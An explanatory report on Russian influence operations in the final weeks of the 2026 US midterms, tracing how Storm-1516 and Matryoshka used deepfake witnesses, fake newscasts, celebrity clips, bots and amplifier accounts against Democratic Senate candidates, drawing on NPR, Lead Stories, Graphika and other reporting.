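# Russian Influence Operations in the Final Weeks of the 2026 US Midterms

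## What was reported in October 2026

In the weeks before the United States midterm elections of November 3, 2026, groups with ties to the Russian state posted false stories and doctored videos online to sway American voters. Researchers call this an influence operation, meaning a covert, organised effort to shape what people in another country believe or do. Most of the known targets were Democrats running for the Senate, and the methods had been used in earlier elections in the United States and Europe.

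Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 Americans were electing all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections preview* (2026), 36 state governors. Republicans, the party of President Donald Trump, held both chambers of Congress going into the vote, according to ABC News' *Control of Congress is up for grabs on Election Day* (2026). Kurunç's *US Midterms 2026* (2026) reported that Democrats needed a net gain of three seats to take the House and four to take the Senate. Recent national polls gave Democrats a lead ranging from high single digits to low double digits, according to *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

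Russia had a stake in the result because Congress votes on American aid to Ukraine, which Russia has been fighting in a full-scale war since 2022. KSL also noted that Trump had in recent weeks eased economic sanctions on Russia and pressed Ukraine harder to stop fighting. A Congress with more supporters of Ukraine might push policy in the opposite direction.

### The NPR report and the people in it

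The best-known account of the campaign is Shannon Bond's four-minute NPR radio piece, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), which aired on October 23. Bond reported that Russian operatives were inventing accusations against Democratic candidates, that week against James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. They were also using AI to alter videos of celebrities and publishing posts that imitated real news outlets. Some of the fabricated news reports accused Democratic candidates of corruption, while other messages portrayed Democrats as turning away from their support for Israel.

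Most of this followed warnings made in September. According to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), *The New York Times* reported on September 18 that classified intelligence assessments found the Kremlin had authorised another online campaign to amplify divisions among Americans. Earlier that month, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, had warned of the celebrity videos, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

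American officials also told the *Times* that the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier Russian efforts. Their assessment and NPR's headline can both be right, because the officials were comparing 2026 with previous campaigns, while Bond was describing a push in the last two weeks before a vote. The officials also spoke a month before the Talarico videos appeared.

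Much of what the public knows comes from a small group of people. Darren Linvill, a professor at Clemson University and co-director of its Media Forensics Hub, has tracked foreign propaganda for years. Lisa Kaplan founded Alethea, a threat intelligence company that analysed how the posts spread. Graphika, a New York firm that studies social networks and online communities, published a report on the Russian operations on the day of Bond's broadcast. Graphika's clients include companies, tech platforms, human rights organisations and universities (Michigan Public, 2024).

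On October 21, Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, told reporters about a classified intelligence report on foreign activity around the election. They also said their access had improved under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

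Linvill, Alethea and Graphika work from accounts, posts and timings, much of which other researchers can examine. The lawmakers, Himes and Warner, were describing a document that the public cannot read, and they belong to the party that they say Russia is attacking. But a Bloomberg story from the week before, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), had given a similar picture, citing unnamed people familiar with US intelligence.

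### How a false claim travels

Linvill told NPR that the Russian playbook is consistent. Someone plants a false claim or divisive story on social media, or on a website posing as a news organisation or think tank. Russian state media, fake automated accounts and, increasingly, paid influencers then repeat it. The operators hope real people will see it and share it on their own.

Bots are social media accounts run by software. They are cheap and can repost something within moments, but few people follow them. Amplifier accounts have large followings and repost an operation's material, sometimes for pay. Linvill compared the arrangement to a shoe company hiring an influencer, because the people who run amplifier accounts belong to the audience they address and know what it wants to hear.

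Passing a claim through such intermediaries is called laundering, by analogy with money laundering. It is meant to hide the claim's origin and make it look as though several people found it independently. Users may see the claim on an account they have followed for years, with no visible sign that it came from Russia.

The fakes vary in how much technology they need. Several of those from 2026 were deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A false headline under a stolen logo requires only image-editing software and could have been made twenty years ago.

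Linvill said that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," but thinks an operation can reinforce beliefs people already hold. The operators therefore attach their fabrications to stories already circulating among Americans, which does not require changing many minds.

Two Russian operations account for most of the material that researchers identified. One, which researchers call Storm-1516, stages false accusations on video, often with actors, and launders them through influencers and fake news sites. It has operated in the West since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, links it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, also links it to the GRU.

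Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, is a bot network that posts fakes bearing the logos of real news outlets. Graphika attributed to it a batch of videos in September that imitated CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*, and Bot Blocker traced the celebrity deepfakes to the same network.

### Influence and interference

At the roundtable on October 21, Himes said he saw "a pretty robust influence environment" but nothing to suggest that anyone had "the capability or the intent" to interfere in the election. Election interference, in the strict sense, means tampering with voter rolls, machines or counts.

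Reporters differed slightly in how strongly they stated the point. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, wrote that no country was pursuing an attack on election infrastructure or votes. KSL reported Himes as saying there was no evidence that any country could get into US election systems and change results. Bond, the most cautious of the three, wrote that there was no indication that foreign countries had been able to do so. All three versions describe an absence of evidence in a classified report, thirteen days before the vote. Drozdiak's sources also knew of no attempt on voting infrastructure or vote counts, and Meduza added that the agencies had found no proven attempt to hack campaign networks either.

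News reports regularly use "interfering in elections" loosely, to mean that Storm-1516 spreads false videos. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), a story from the Associated Press, reports that the Russian Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about the 2026 videos but has in the past denied interfering in American elections. Because the word is used loosely, it is unclear whether that denial covers only hacking, which is the strict meaning, or propaganda as well.

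Lies about the voting process are hard to classify. Himes said that Russian messages were telling Americans not to trust their voting machines, and in 2024 Storm-1516 released a fake video of ballots for Trump being torn up. Such a video concerns the mechanics of voting, but it counts as influence because it targets people's beliefs about the count without altering any ballots or the count itself. Researchers told NPR that they expected more such lies around election day.

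Himes and Warner had a domestic reason to insist on the difference. They feared that Trump, who never accepted his defeat in 2020, would contest a bad result in 2026 by claiming that foreigners had hacked the vote. Drozdiak reported that Trump had already used a prime-time address that summer to accuse China of interfering in the 2020 election. Himes and Warner therefore asked Clayton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, to be available on election day. Matishak wrote that if Trump claimed the vote had been hacked, Himes could at least say on television that no briefing had supported the claim. Himes considered this a first step and did not expect it to end the crisis.

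### What Russia is after

Researchers infer Russia's aims largely from what the operators post and whom they attack. Linvill says "the main issue for Russia is and has to be Ukraine." Bond's report lists two other aims, sharpening divisions among Americans and weakening their confidence in democracy.

A made-up corruption story about a Senate candidate can bear on the war in Ukraine, because a politician who loses the seat can no longer vote for aid, but this link is not obvious from the posts. In Linvill's account, the operators aim to damage the candidate and will use any theme that makes a politician look degenerate, corrupt or incapable. One of Drozdiak's sources likewise said that Russian actors were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine.

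It is less clear whether the campaign is directed against Democrats or against supporters of Ukraine. Warner said that Russia had spread disinformation to undermine Democrats in every election cycle since 2016. Yet he and Himes told reporters that, according to the classified report, Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. The public evidence leans towards the first reading. According to NV, the Senate candidates whom the *Times* listed as targets in September were all Democrats: Jon Ossoff, the sitting senator from Georgia, and candidates in Ohio, North Carolina, Maine, New Hampshire, Alaska, Michigan, Texas and Iowa. But the list alone cannot show which reading is correct, because the same pattern would appear if Russia cared only about Ukraine and judged Democrats more likely to support it.

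The aim of spreading distrust extends beyond any single race. Himes spoke of an effort "to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy." Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, made a similar point in 2024, telling PolitiFact that Russia is invested in undermining American institutions and the country's reputation abroad, and that it puts in extra resources during elections.

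Kaplan told NPR that in the last posts before the vote, the operators are trying less to shape opinions than to stir up anger or fear, and so affect who turns out. Kaplan has come to think of Russia as "essentially a dark money PAC", a political group that spends on elections without disclosing its donors. On this view, people should expect Russian posts, as they would a PAC's advertisements, and ask whether the posts influence anyone.

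Drozdiak pointed out that the effect on the midterms is hard to determine because some efforts may be meant to shift opinion on a broad subject, such as support for Ukraine, rather than to decide a particular race. Unlike an attempt to defeat one candidate, an attempt to weaken that support has no result on election night.

Drozdiak's sources said Russia was the most aggressive of the foreign powers active online. They said China-backed efforts concentrated on races that bear on US-China policy, while Iranian efforts aimed to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. According to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Graphika reported on October 30 that accounts tied to Spamouflage, a long-running network with likely links to China, were posing as American voters on X, but Linvill saw "no chance" of the network tipping any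 real political conversation.

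## How Storm-1516 stages and spreads a false accusation

Storm-1516 gets its name from Microsoft, which labels emerging groups with the word "Storm" and a four-digit number. The operation releases new stories often, and many of them fail to spread. By early October 2024, Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had tracked at least 52 of its stories in about fourteen months, PolitiFact reported. VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors online foreign interference, counted 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP* (2026). The two teams may have defined a story differently, but both counts come to a little under four a month.

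Zadrozny (2024) reported in *How Russian propaganda reaches and influences the U.S.*, an NBC News investigation, that some of the videos never spread widely, while others reached top political influencers and even members of Congress. Because the operators release a new story almost every week, the campaign can still succeed when most of the stories fail.

VIGINUM's account of how a fake usually spreads, as summarised by YAC News, largely matches Linvill's but places the fake news sites in the middle. These sites present the first post as a news report, and Russian state media and embassies then spread it further.

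In the 2026 midterms the operators seem to have taken a shorter route. The best-documented case is two videos that appeared on X on October 20 and made a false accusation about James Talarico, the Democrat running against the Republican Ken Paxton for a Senate seat in Texas. NPR followed the claim from a new account to a group of bots, then to accounts with large followings, and then into replies to politicians and journalists, all on X.

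### Choosing the accusation

Talarico taught English and language arts at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013, and the operators built their story on that job. In a post, they presented a man as a former pupil and had him falsely accuse Talarico of sexual assault. *Fact Check* (2026), published on October 21 by the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories, found that the school, subject and year in the post all matched Talarico's teaching job.

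Such details are easy to collect because candidates publish their biographies. A viewer who looks Talarico up will find that the teaching job was real and may take that as partial confirmation, although it isn't evidence of a crime. The rest of the story is much harder to check from a phone. Lead Stories searched for news reports of an assault and found none, but a suspicious viewer who gets the same result can suppose that the press missed or buried the story.

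Linvill's observation that the operation reinforces beliefs people already hold suggests that the video was intended for Texans who already distrusted Talarico. They need less proof than someone who likes him probably would, and may share the video without checking it.

In 2024 Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, who, like Talarico, is a former teacher. The operators may have chosen the theme for Talarico just because they had used it before, without closely studying what worries Texas voters.

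### Staging the witness

Storm-1516 has specialised in fake witnesses from the start. Zadrozny dated its first whistleblower video to autumn 2023. A person can make an accusation on camera without showing any documents, and viewers then have little to judge except the speaker's manner.

For the Talarico videos, the operators stole the name and likeness of a real man whom Talarico had taught. Lead Stories reached him by telephone on October 21, the day after the videos appeared. He had watched the footage and said that the person in it was not him. He said Talarico had been a great teacher and had never behaved improperly towards him or, as far as he had seen, any other pupil. He suspected that someone had made the video using pictures and posts from his Facebook account.

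A stolen identity holds up better than an invented one on a first check, because anyone who searches for the name will find a real person with a real connection to the school. But a real person can also deny the story, and in this case the person named as its only witness did so within about a day. If the witness is invented, reporters have nobody to call. The operators had tried that in September 2024, when a woman using what PolitiFact treated as a made-up name falsely accused Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, of a hit-and-run.

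The theft also harms the man, whose name is now attached to a story of abuse that never happened to him. He cannot make the accounts that copied the story take it down.

Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces for someone else's. Lead Stories noticed that the lips did not quite match the audio and that the body and background stayed unusually still. The former pupil called the video "very bad AI." Many viewers scrolling quickly on a small screen may not have noticed these flaws.

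### A new account and fifteen bots

The videos first appeared in October 2026 on an X account created the month before. The account used the former pupil's name and had few followers. The post was written in the first person, so it looked like a victim coming forward rather than a news report.

The account's location was unclear. Its profile listed the United States, but X displayed a notice that the account might be using a proxy, such as a virtual private network, which can disguise a user's location. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, found that X listed Romania as the country where the owner had signed up. PolitiFact reported this on October 22, in a fact-check that Ravitch (2026) reposted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico ... to be AI Fake*. PolitiFact's summary described the account as "based in Romania", but the listing covers only the sign-up in September,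 when the owner could also have used a proxy.

A new account suits the operators because it has no history to examine and they lose nothing when X shuts it down, but hardly anyone sees what it posts.

The date may have been deliberate. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) pointed out that Texas had opened early voting the day before, on October 19. Texans were therefore voting while the claim spread, and anyone who believed it when they voted could not change their vote after seeing a correction. The timing of one video proves little about intent, but Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, told the Associated Press that the Talarico video was "consistent with previous disinformation campaigns released close to Election Day."

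A network of 15 accounts, all of which Linvill flagged as bots, shared the post at once. Few people follow these accounts, so their reposts alone cannot have brought the video much of an audience, and NPR did not report what effect they had. The reposts may have made the post look less ignored. They may also have been meant to make X's recommendation system treat the post as popular, though 15 is a small number for that.

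### Passing the claim to large accounts

About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings shared one of the two clips. Researchers told NPR that all three had amplified Storm-1516's stories before.

NPR did not explain the delay. Someone may have sent the amplifiers the clip and waited for them to post it, or the account owners may have found the video on their own, since 12 hours is long enough for a post to spread.

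The three accounts wrote new posts, which appeared under their own names, instead of reposting the original. A repost on X would have shown the name of the original account, which had few followers and only a month of history. Writing new posts laundered the accusation using only the site's ordinary functions.

This step probably also did the most to increase the audience. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one of the videos in the first 24 hours. NPR did not break down the views by account, so the three amplifiers' share is unknown, but the bots and the original account had few followers.

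### Replies to politicians and journalists

Other X accounts then began posting the claim in replies to politicians and journalists, sharing the large accounts' posts instead of the original. A journalist who opened such a reply would see an established account making the accusation, which put the claim one step further from whoever had made the video.

People who follow a senator often read the replies to the senator's posts, so a reply can reach people who don't follow the account that posted it. It may also reach the politician or journalist it addresses. If a politician repeats the claim, that becomes news, and reporters then have to cover it, even if only to say that the claim is false.

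When reporters cover a fake, they tell some readers about an accusation they would otherwise have missed. If reporters ignore it, the fake goes unanswered for people who have already seen it. Even an indignant denial repeats the story, which is what the operators want. NPR did not name any politician or journalist who shared the Talarico videos as true.

In a statement to PolitiFact and the AP, a spokesperson for Talarico's campaign blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" without repeating the accusation.

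### What X removed, and what stayed up

By late on October 21, the day after the videos appeared, X had suspended the account that first posted them and one of the three large accounts. The owners of the other two large accounts had taken down their posts. NPR did not report why. The owners may have learned that the video was fake, or they may have wanted to avoid being suspended too.

These removals covered the four most important posts that researchers had identified, but not the copies. PolitiFact found on October 22 that other accounts had since shared the claim. On October 27, a week after the first Talarico post, the AP could still find copies of the fakes against Senate candidates, some with hundreds of shares, according to the version of its story that MPR News carried.

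The operators' method makes this outcome likely, because each time a claim passes from one account to another, someone may create a new post that X has to find and judge separately. Suspending the first account is therefore most useful in the first hours, before larger accounts take up the story. In the Talarico case, they took it up after about half a day.

### The false newscast about Sherrod Brown

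Six days after the Talarico videos, the operation tried a different format in Ohio. Shortly before 3 p.m. local time on October 26, an account called X_Global_tv posted a one-minute clip that looked like a report from WOIO, Cleveland's Channel 19. In it, a newsreader's voice said that former staff members had accused Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. Both the report and the accusation were fake. Brown, a Democrat and former senator, was running against the sitting senator, Republican Jon Husted. Ohioans had been voting early for more than two weeks.

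Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) of October 28 shows how the clip was made. The clip opens with genuine footage of a WOIO anchor from an October 21 broadcast, with the real time and temperature in the corner of the screen. The first few words also match the broadcast. The anchor then introduced a story about an attack ad in the governor's race, but in the fake an AI-generated voice replaces this with the invented story about Brown.

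Farid called the Brown video "a fairly low-tech fake." The makers needed a few seconds of the station's footage, a synthetic voice and some photographs. They did not need an actor or a convincing artificial face, because the anchor was real and viewers saw her only briefly.

The photographs showed real people who had worked for Brown. One of them, who had been an intern several years earlier, told the AP that any claims the clip attributed to her were "completely made up." She was upset that the makers had used her name and reputation to make the allegation, and that it also harmed Brown. She said the video showed why Congress should regulate what she called "AI slop on the internet."

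As in Texas, the operators used the identities of real people who had worked for the candidate, so that a viewer who searched for the names could confirm the connection. They also wrote into the script that the supposed victims had kept silent because they feared nobody would believe them. A viewer who found no complaint from the time could then see that as consistent with the story.

A fake newscast depends less on amplifiers for credibility than a fake witness does. The Talarico videos showed one unknown man making an accusation, and other accounts had to make it look credible. The Brown clip posed as a report from a local station that many voters in northeast Ohio would recognise, as if professional journalists had already looked into the accusation. The format's weakness is that anyone can check the station's website. Lead Stories did so and found no such report there, or in Google News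 or Yahoo News.

Less is public about how the Brown clip spread. Lead Stories compared timestamps and found that a second account posted it more than seven and a half hours after X_Global_tv. The gap resembles the half-day delay in the Talarico case, but it is impossible to tell from the timestamps whether the second account's owner was connected to the operation or had merely come across the clip. The Gnida Project, an anonymous research group, attributed the video to Storm-1516 on the day it appeared. X suspended X_Global_tv, but the second account's post was still up when Lead Stories examined it on October 28.

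Another fake newscast used the branding of the Maine television station WABI and falsely reported that Troy Jackson, the state's Democratic candidate for the Senate, had threatened staff. The station's general manager confirmed that WABI had not produced, aired or authorised it, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) of October 29, and a detection tool rated the audio 99.1% likely to be AI-generated. YAC News counts Jackson as Storm-1516's third Senate target. The station's denial shows that the video is fake, but not who made it, and others could easily copy the format. Until a research group publishes evidence linking the video to Storm-1516, the attribution is weaker than in the Talarico and Brown cases.

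### Fake news sites and state media

Storm-1516 has relied on fake news sites and Russian state media in other campaigns, but neither appears in NPR's account of how the Talarico claim spread.

A fake news site lets users share a video as part of what looks like an article, with a headline and a publication's name, instead of as a clip from an unknown account. In 2024, the operators invented a San Francisco news outlet and published an article to accompany a video falsely accusing Harris of a hit-and-run. Microsoft identified the woman who played the victim as an actor. Posts by right-leaning users who cited the story drew millions of views, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign*.

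Since April 2025 the operators have impersonated real news outlets as well as inventing them, which lets them borrow an established reputation. *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that NewsGuard had found them using the branding of nine news organisations, including *The Sun*, the *Kyiv Independent* and France Télévisions. In November 2025 they set up a website resembling Page Six, the *New York Post*'s gossip section, and used it to publish a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a $29 million townhouse. The story drew 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts, an average of about 3,900 a post, although a few popular accounts may have supplied most of the total. The false Cleveland newscast used the same tactic with local television.

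Many of these sites lead back to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy now based in Moscow. NewsGuard identified 19 false narratives that apparently came from Dougan's network between September 2023 and May 2024, and found that Russian state media, Kremlin officials and bots regularly repeated the network's claims. Sources differ on how separate that network is from Storm-1516. Euromaidan Press says in its headline that "a Florida ex-cop" runs the whole operation, while YAC News describes a separate network, called CopyCop, that hosts many of Storm-1516's fakes. Counts for the two are harder to compare because the same false story may be included in both.

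*400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) analysed NewsGuard's database of more than 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine. It found that influence operations overtook official state outlets as the largest source of such claims in 2025, and it singled out Storm-1516 as increasingly prolific. The analysis covers only claims about the war and does not measure how many people saw or believed them.

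The Pravda network's 280 websites republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, which helps a story spread between countries. In an American Senate race, open support from Russian outlets could hurt a story's credibility, because a Russian broadcaster's logo reveals the origin that the operators have worked to hide. That may be one reason the Talarico claim spread through accounts that looked American.

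### Influencers and money

Linvill sees the operators relying more on paid influencers, but there is little public evidence of payment in 2026. NPR reported that one of the three large accounts that shared the Talarico video had sought paid partnerships on X.

An advertisement of this kind shows how recruitment could work, because it gives any potential buyer, including a dishonest one, a way to contact the influencer. The buyer can use a false name or an intermediary, supply a video with suggested wording, and never mention Russia. The influencer might not know who is paying and might prefer not to ask.

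The owner was looking for sponsors but may have shared the Talarico video without payment, out of belief in the accusation or because it was likely to attract attention. All three accounts had amplified earlier Storm-1516 stories, which could reflect a standing paid arrangement or a preference for stories that damage Democrats. NPR did not report a sum, a contract or a payer.

There is better evidence of payments for production. Linvill told PolitiFact that the group had used a paid actor from West Africa in its 2024 attack on Walz. According to YAC News, Linvill's team found that the operation had repeatedly hired West African migrants living in St Petersburg as actors. YAC News also reported a December 2024 US Treasury finding that the GRU had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. A year later, the British government imposed sanctions on the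 same think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516.

Payments to influencers are harder to document than the use of actors or websites. Researchers can recognize an actor who appears in several videos and trace a website's registration or hosting. But they generally learn of a private message offering money for a post only if either party talks or an investigator obtains the messages or bank records.

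## How Matryoshka imitates celebrities and news outlets

Matryoshka's operators run a large stock of fake accounts and use them to post short videos that appear to come from CNN, *The New York Times* and other outlets Americans know. They mostly do without the influencers that Storm-1516 depends on to carry a story to a large audience.

Bot Blocker, the project that warned of the celebrity videos in September and posts on X as Antibot4Navalny, named the network Matryoshka after the Russian nesting doll. It chose the name because the bots hide behind one another and spread a fake in layers across several platforms, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Bot Blocker gave The Insider, an investigative outlet that publishes in Russian and English, the details of the first midterm videos.

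### The parts of the network

The Insider describes a mix of bots, anonymous platforms and trolls (people who post under false names to mislead or provoke). The operators create many fake profiles, some posing as ordinary people and others as independent news outlets or think tanks. These accounts publish dozens of posts a day and copy the way local people write.

The disguises support each other. The same claim can look like public opinion when it comes from an account posing as an ordinary voter, and like research when it comes from one posing as a think tank.

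The operators also generally publish identical material on several social media platforms simultaneously, but the midterm posts that The Insider described in September were all on X. If one platform removes a post, the copies elsewhere stay up. Simultaneous posting also makes the source harder to find. Researchers traced the Talarico accusation to a single new account, but when many copies appear at once, there may be no first post to trace. However, the timing looks suspicious because unconnected people rarely publish the same video at the same minute.

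Most of the fakes carry a stolen logo, usually from a well-known Western news outlet and sometimes from a human rights group. As with the false Cleveland newscast, the logo provides credibility that the accounts lack. Strangers often share genuine CNN clips on X, so viewers have no reason to expect the person posting one to be a journalist or to have a long history on the site.

Other people's bots sometimes amplify what appear to be Matryoshka's videos. In the last hours of the 2024 presidential campaign, videos on X imitated the FBI and several news organisations. One looked like an MSNBC story and contained an invented quotation from Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found that the videos matched Matryoshka's style and appeared to be Russian, but that a Chinese bot network had amplified them. Anyone who had looked only at the reposting accounts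 would have blamed China. The finding doesn't establish that the two governments were cooperating, because people who run bots may copy whatever is circulating or sell reposts to anyone.

### Fakes sent to fact-checkers

The network's other name, Operation Overload, refers to its operators' practice of sending their fakes directly to fact-checkers and newsrooms, by email and in replies on X, and asking them to check whether the material is genuine.

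A competent fact-checker will conclude that the clip is fake. But calling an actor's agent and searching an outlet's archive takes much longer than producing a clip, and it keeps the reporter from checking anything else. A published correction also spreads the fake, and its readers may be the largest audience available to accounts with hardly any real followers. The Insider did not report any such messages about the September videos.

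Editors who find the fakes on their own face the same problem. The Insider withheld its links to the original posts to avoid helping the videos spread, but it printed the hashtags. On September 24, Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) put the actors' names and the campaign's slogan in its headline, which helps people who search for the actors after seeing the clips. But bots had inflated the view counts on many of the network's posts, so few people may have needed a correction. Withholding the links was probably the better choice for clips that had reached few people.

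The operators may also have started to fake clips of people who expose them. *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (Shalev, 2026) reported on September 17 that fake clips showed Brandy Zadrozny appearing to retract her reporting on the campaign. Zadrozny, who wrote the 2024 NBC News investigation of Russian propaganda, now works for MS NOW, formerly MSNBC. Shalev interprets the clips as a sign that the operators expect exposure and do not mind it. That would fit with the network's past invitations to fact-checkers to look at its work, but Shalev is the only source for the Zadrozny clips.

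### Sixteen videos in two days

The Insider published Bot Blocker's warning about the midterms on September 12 in *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), the Russian original of its report. Bot Blocker had passed on information about 16 videos from the previous two days. The Insider counted at least eight posts on X on September 11 and 12, each with two videos, which accounts for all 16.

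The people in the videos included Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Lea Thompson, Alyson Hannigan, Eric Roberts and Jeri Ryan. Several became famous decades ago, such as Lloyd and Thompson in *Back to the Future*. The operators may have wanted to reach older Americans, who vote in midterms at higher rates than young people. They may equally have picked actors for whom they had suitable footage.

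Lautman (2026) explained in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that the operators took real footage of the celebrities, altered the audio and added CNN's logo. Because the faces and settings were real, a viewer looking for signs of an artificial face would have found few, except perhaps around the lips.

Most of the videos followed one script. The celebrity claims to be unable to vote for the Democrats after learning something disturbing about them, accuses them of wrongdoing, and ends by asking viewers to share the clip and not to support the party's candidates on November 3. The celebrities appear to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles, and to accuse them of corruption, promoting hormone therapy, encouraging people to reject family and faith, and supporting "the Zelensky regime".

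Reusing one script with different faces saves the operators work. The script also presents each speaker as someone who has turned against the Democrats. Many viewers expect Hollywood actors to favour Democrats, and The Insider noted that people have traditionally regarded CNN as sympathetic to the party too. An attack on Democrats sounds more credible from these presumed supporters than from a conservative actor under the Fox News logo, because the speaker seems to gain nothing by it.

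The last accusation fits the script badly. Russian officials use the phrase "the Zelensky regime", but an American actor explaining a change of heart about the midterms would be unlikely to. The accusation also brings Ukraine, which Linvill considers Russia's main issue, into a video otherwise about American quarrels over sex, religion and crime. Whoever wrote the script either did not notice that the phrase sounded foreign or had to include it.

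Each video carried the hashtags #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The first was neutral enough for anyone discussing the election to use, so it could place the fakes among genuine posts. Few people would have searched for the second before the operators began promoting it, but it gave their clips a common slogan and made them easy for researchers to find.

### The attack on Roy Cooper

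Some of the September clips attacked individual candidates. The Insider cited one about Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina and the state's Democratic Senate candidate. The clip accused him of saying that Americans who want cheap groceries must let in another 12 to 15 million immigrants.

Unlike most accusations in the series, this one alleges an unpopular opinion rather than a crime. It combines two subjects that many voters cared about, immigration and the price of food, in an argument a politician might actually make. Viewers cannot dismiss it as quickly as the claim that a whole party consists of criminals. It also needs no witness, victim or document. To refute it, Cooper's campaign would have to show that Cooper had never said such a thing, which would require talking about immigration.

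Shalev reported that the clips also named Jon Ossoff in Georgia and James Talarico in Texas. If so, Matryoshka was attacking Talarico about five weeks before Storm-1516 released its videos of the fake pupil. *The New York Times* listed the Texas race among Russian targets in September, so the two operations could have chosen Talarico without coordinating.

Accounts of the campaign disagree about what the fake celebrities asked people to do. Shalev wrote that the fake Parker tells Democrats not to vote. The Insider, which had the original posts, and Lautman both describe a request not to vote for Democrats, and their version is safer to rely on. But the two requests might have a similar effect, because a lifelong Democrat who believed the clip would be more likely to stay home than to vote Republican. Kaplan thinks that by the end of the campaign the operators were trying to affect turnout.

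### From a slogan to scores of clips

The operators soon began imitating other outlets besides CNN. The clips that Lead Stories examined on September 24 used the name of *The New York Times* and falsely presented Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin as supporters of a movement called "All Democrats Are Criminals", which had been a hashtag twelve days earlier. Graphika's batch from the same month also included imitations of the BBC.

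By mid-October there was much more of this material. On October 16 Bloomberg published an investigation of the network's posts, separate from Drozdiak's story. In the passage quoted by Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), Bloomberg dated the first celebrity clips to early September and named Robert De Niro and Cher alongside Julia Roberts. Some clips invited people to join the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals campaign, and scores of others falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct.

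The 16 videos were therefore only a fraction of the network's output, and they may not have been the first. Bloomberg's figure of "scores" covers roughly six weeks, so it is unclear how many of the corruption clips date from October. But the network had expanded from attacking the party as a whole to attacking more of its candidates. Cooper had won statewide elections in North Carolina before, and an accusation of personal corruption might give voters there a specific reason to reject him, which an attack on all Democrats does not.

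Matryoshka made scores of clips in a few weeks, which probably limited their quality. Storm-1516's operators had found out where Talarico taught and who had been in the class, and doing that much research for every clip would take a large staff.

Other fakes were about celebrities who do support Democrats. Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, described videos with the logos of *The New York Times* and ABC News that carried false stories about stars taking money to back the party. These contradict the earlier clips, in which the stars had turned against Democrats, but hardly any viewer would see enough of the videos to notice. The two stories also suit different people. Someone who knows that an actor still campaigns for Democrats will not believe the actor has turned against them, but may believe the campaigning is paid.

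The operators could do all this without a new organisation, by giving existing accounts a new script, new faces and new hashtags. The same network had attacked French and German politicians that summer, and The Insider reported on a fake about German money for Ukrainian drones only four days before it reported on the midterms.

### Matryoshka and Storm-1516 compared

| | Storm-1516 | Matryoshka |
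|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make people believe a particular accusation, usually against one politician | Fill social media with many hostile claims, against a party or its candidates |
| Usual format | Staged witness or false news report | Short clip or post under a real outlet's logo, often with a celebrity |
| Accounts used | A new account for the story, then a small group of bots | Many fake profiles posing as people, outlets or think tanks |
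| Who spreads the material | Influencers with large followings; in other campaigns also fake news sites and state media | Mainly the network's own bots |
| Number of items | 77 operations from August 2023 to March 2025, by VIGINUM's count | 16 celebrity videos in two days in September 2026; scores of other clips by October 16 |

The last row is only a rough guide because VIGINUM counted operations, each of which may include several videos and articles, while The Insider and Bloomberg counted clips. Even so, the difference in pace is large. Storm-1516 averaged about four operations a month, while Matryoshka released four times as many videos in two days.

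Matryoshka's operators post from accounts they control, which probably limits their effect on voters. They don't have to persuade or pay anyone to post, but they also lack the audience that an influencer brings. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reported that the network's posts on X drew almost no likes or reposts. The celebrities' fame and the outlets' logos could make a clip more convincing to people who saw it, but could not get the clip to them.

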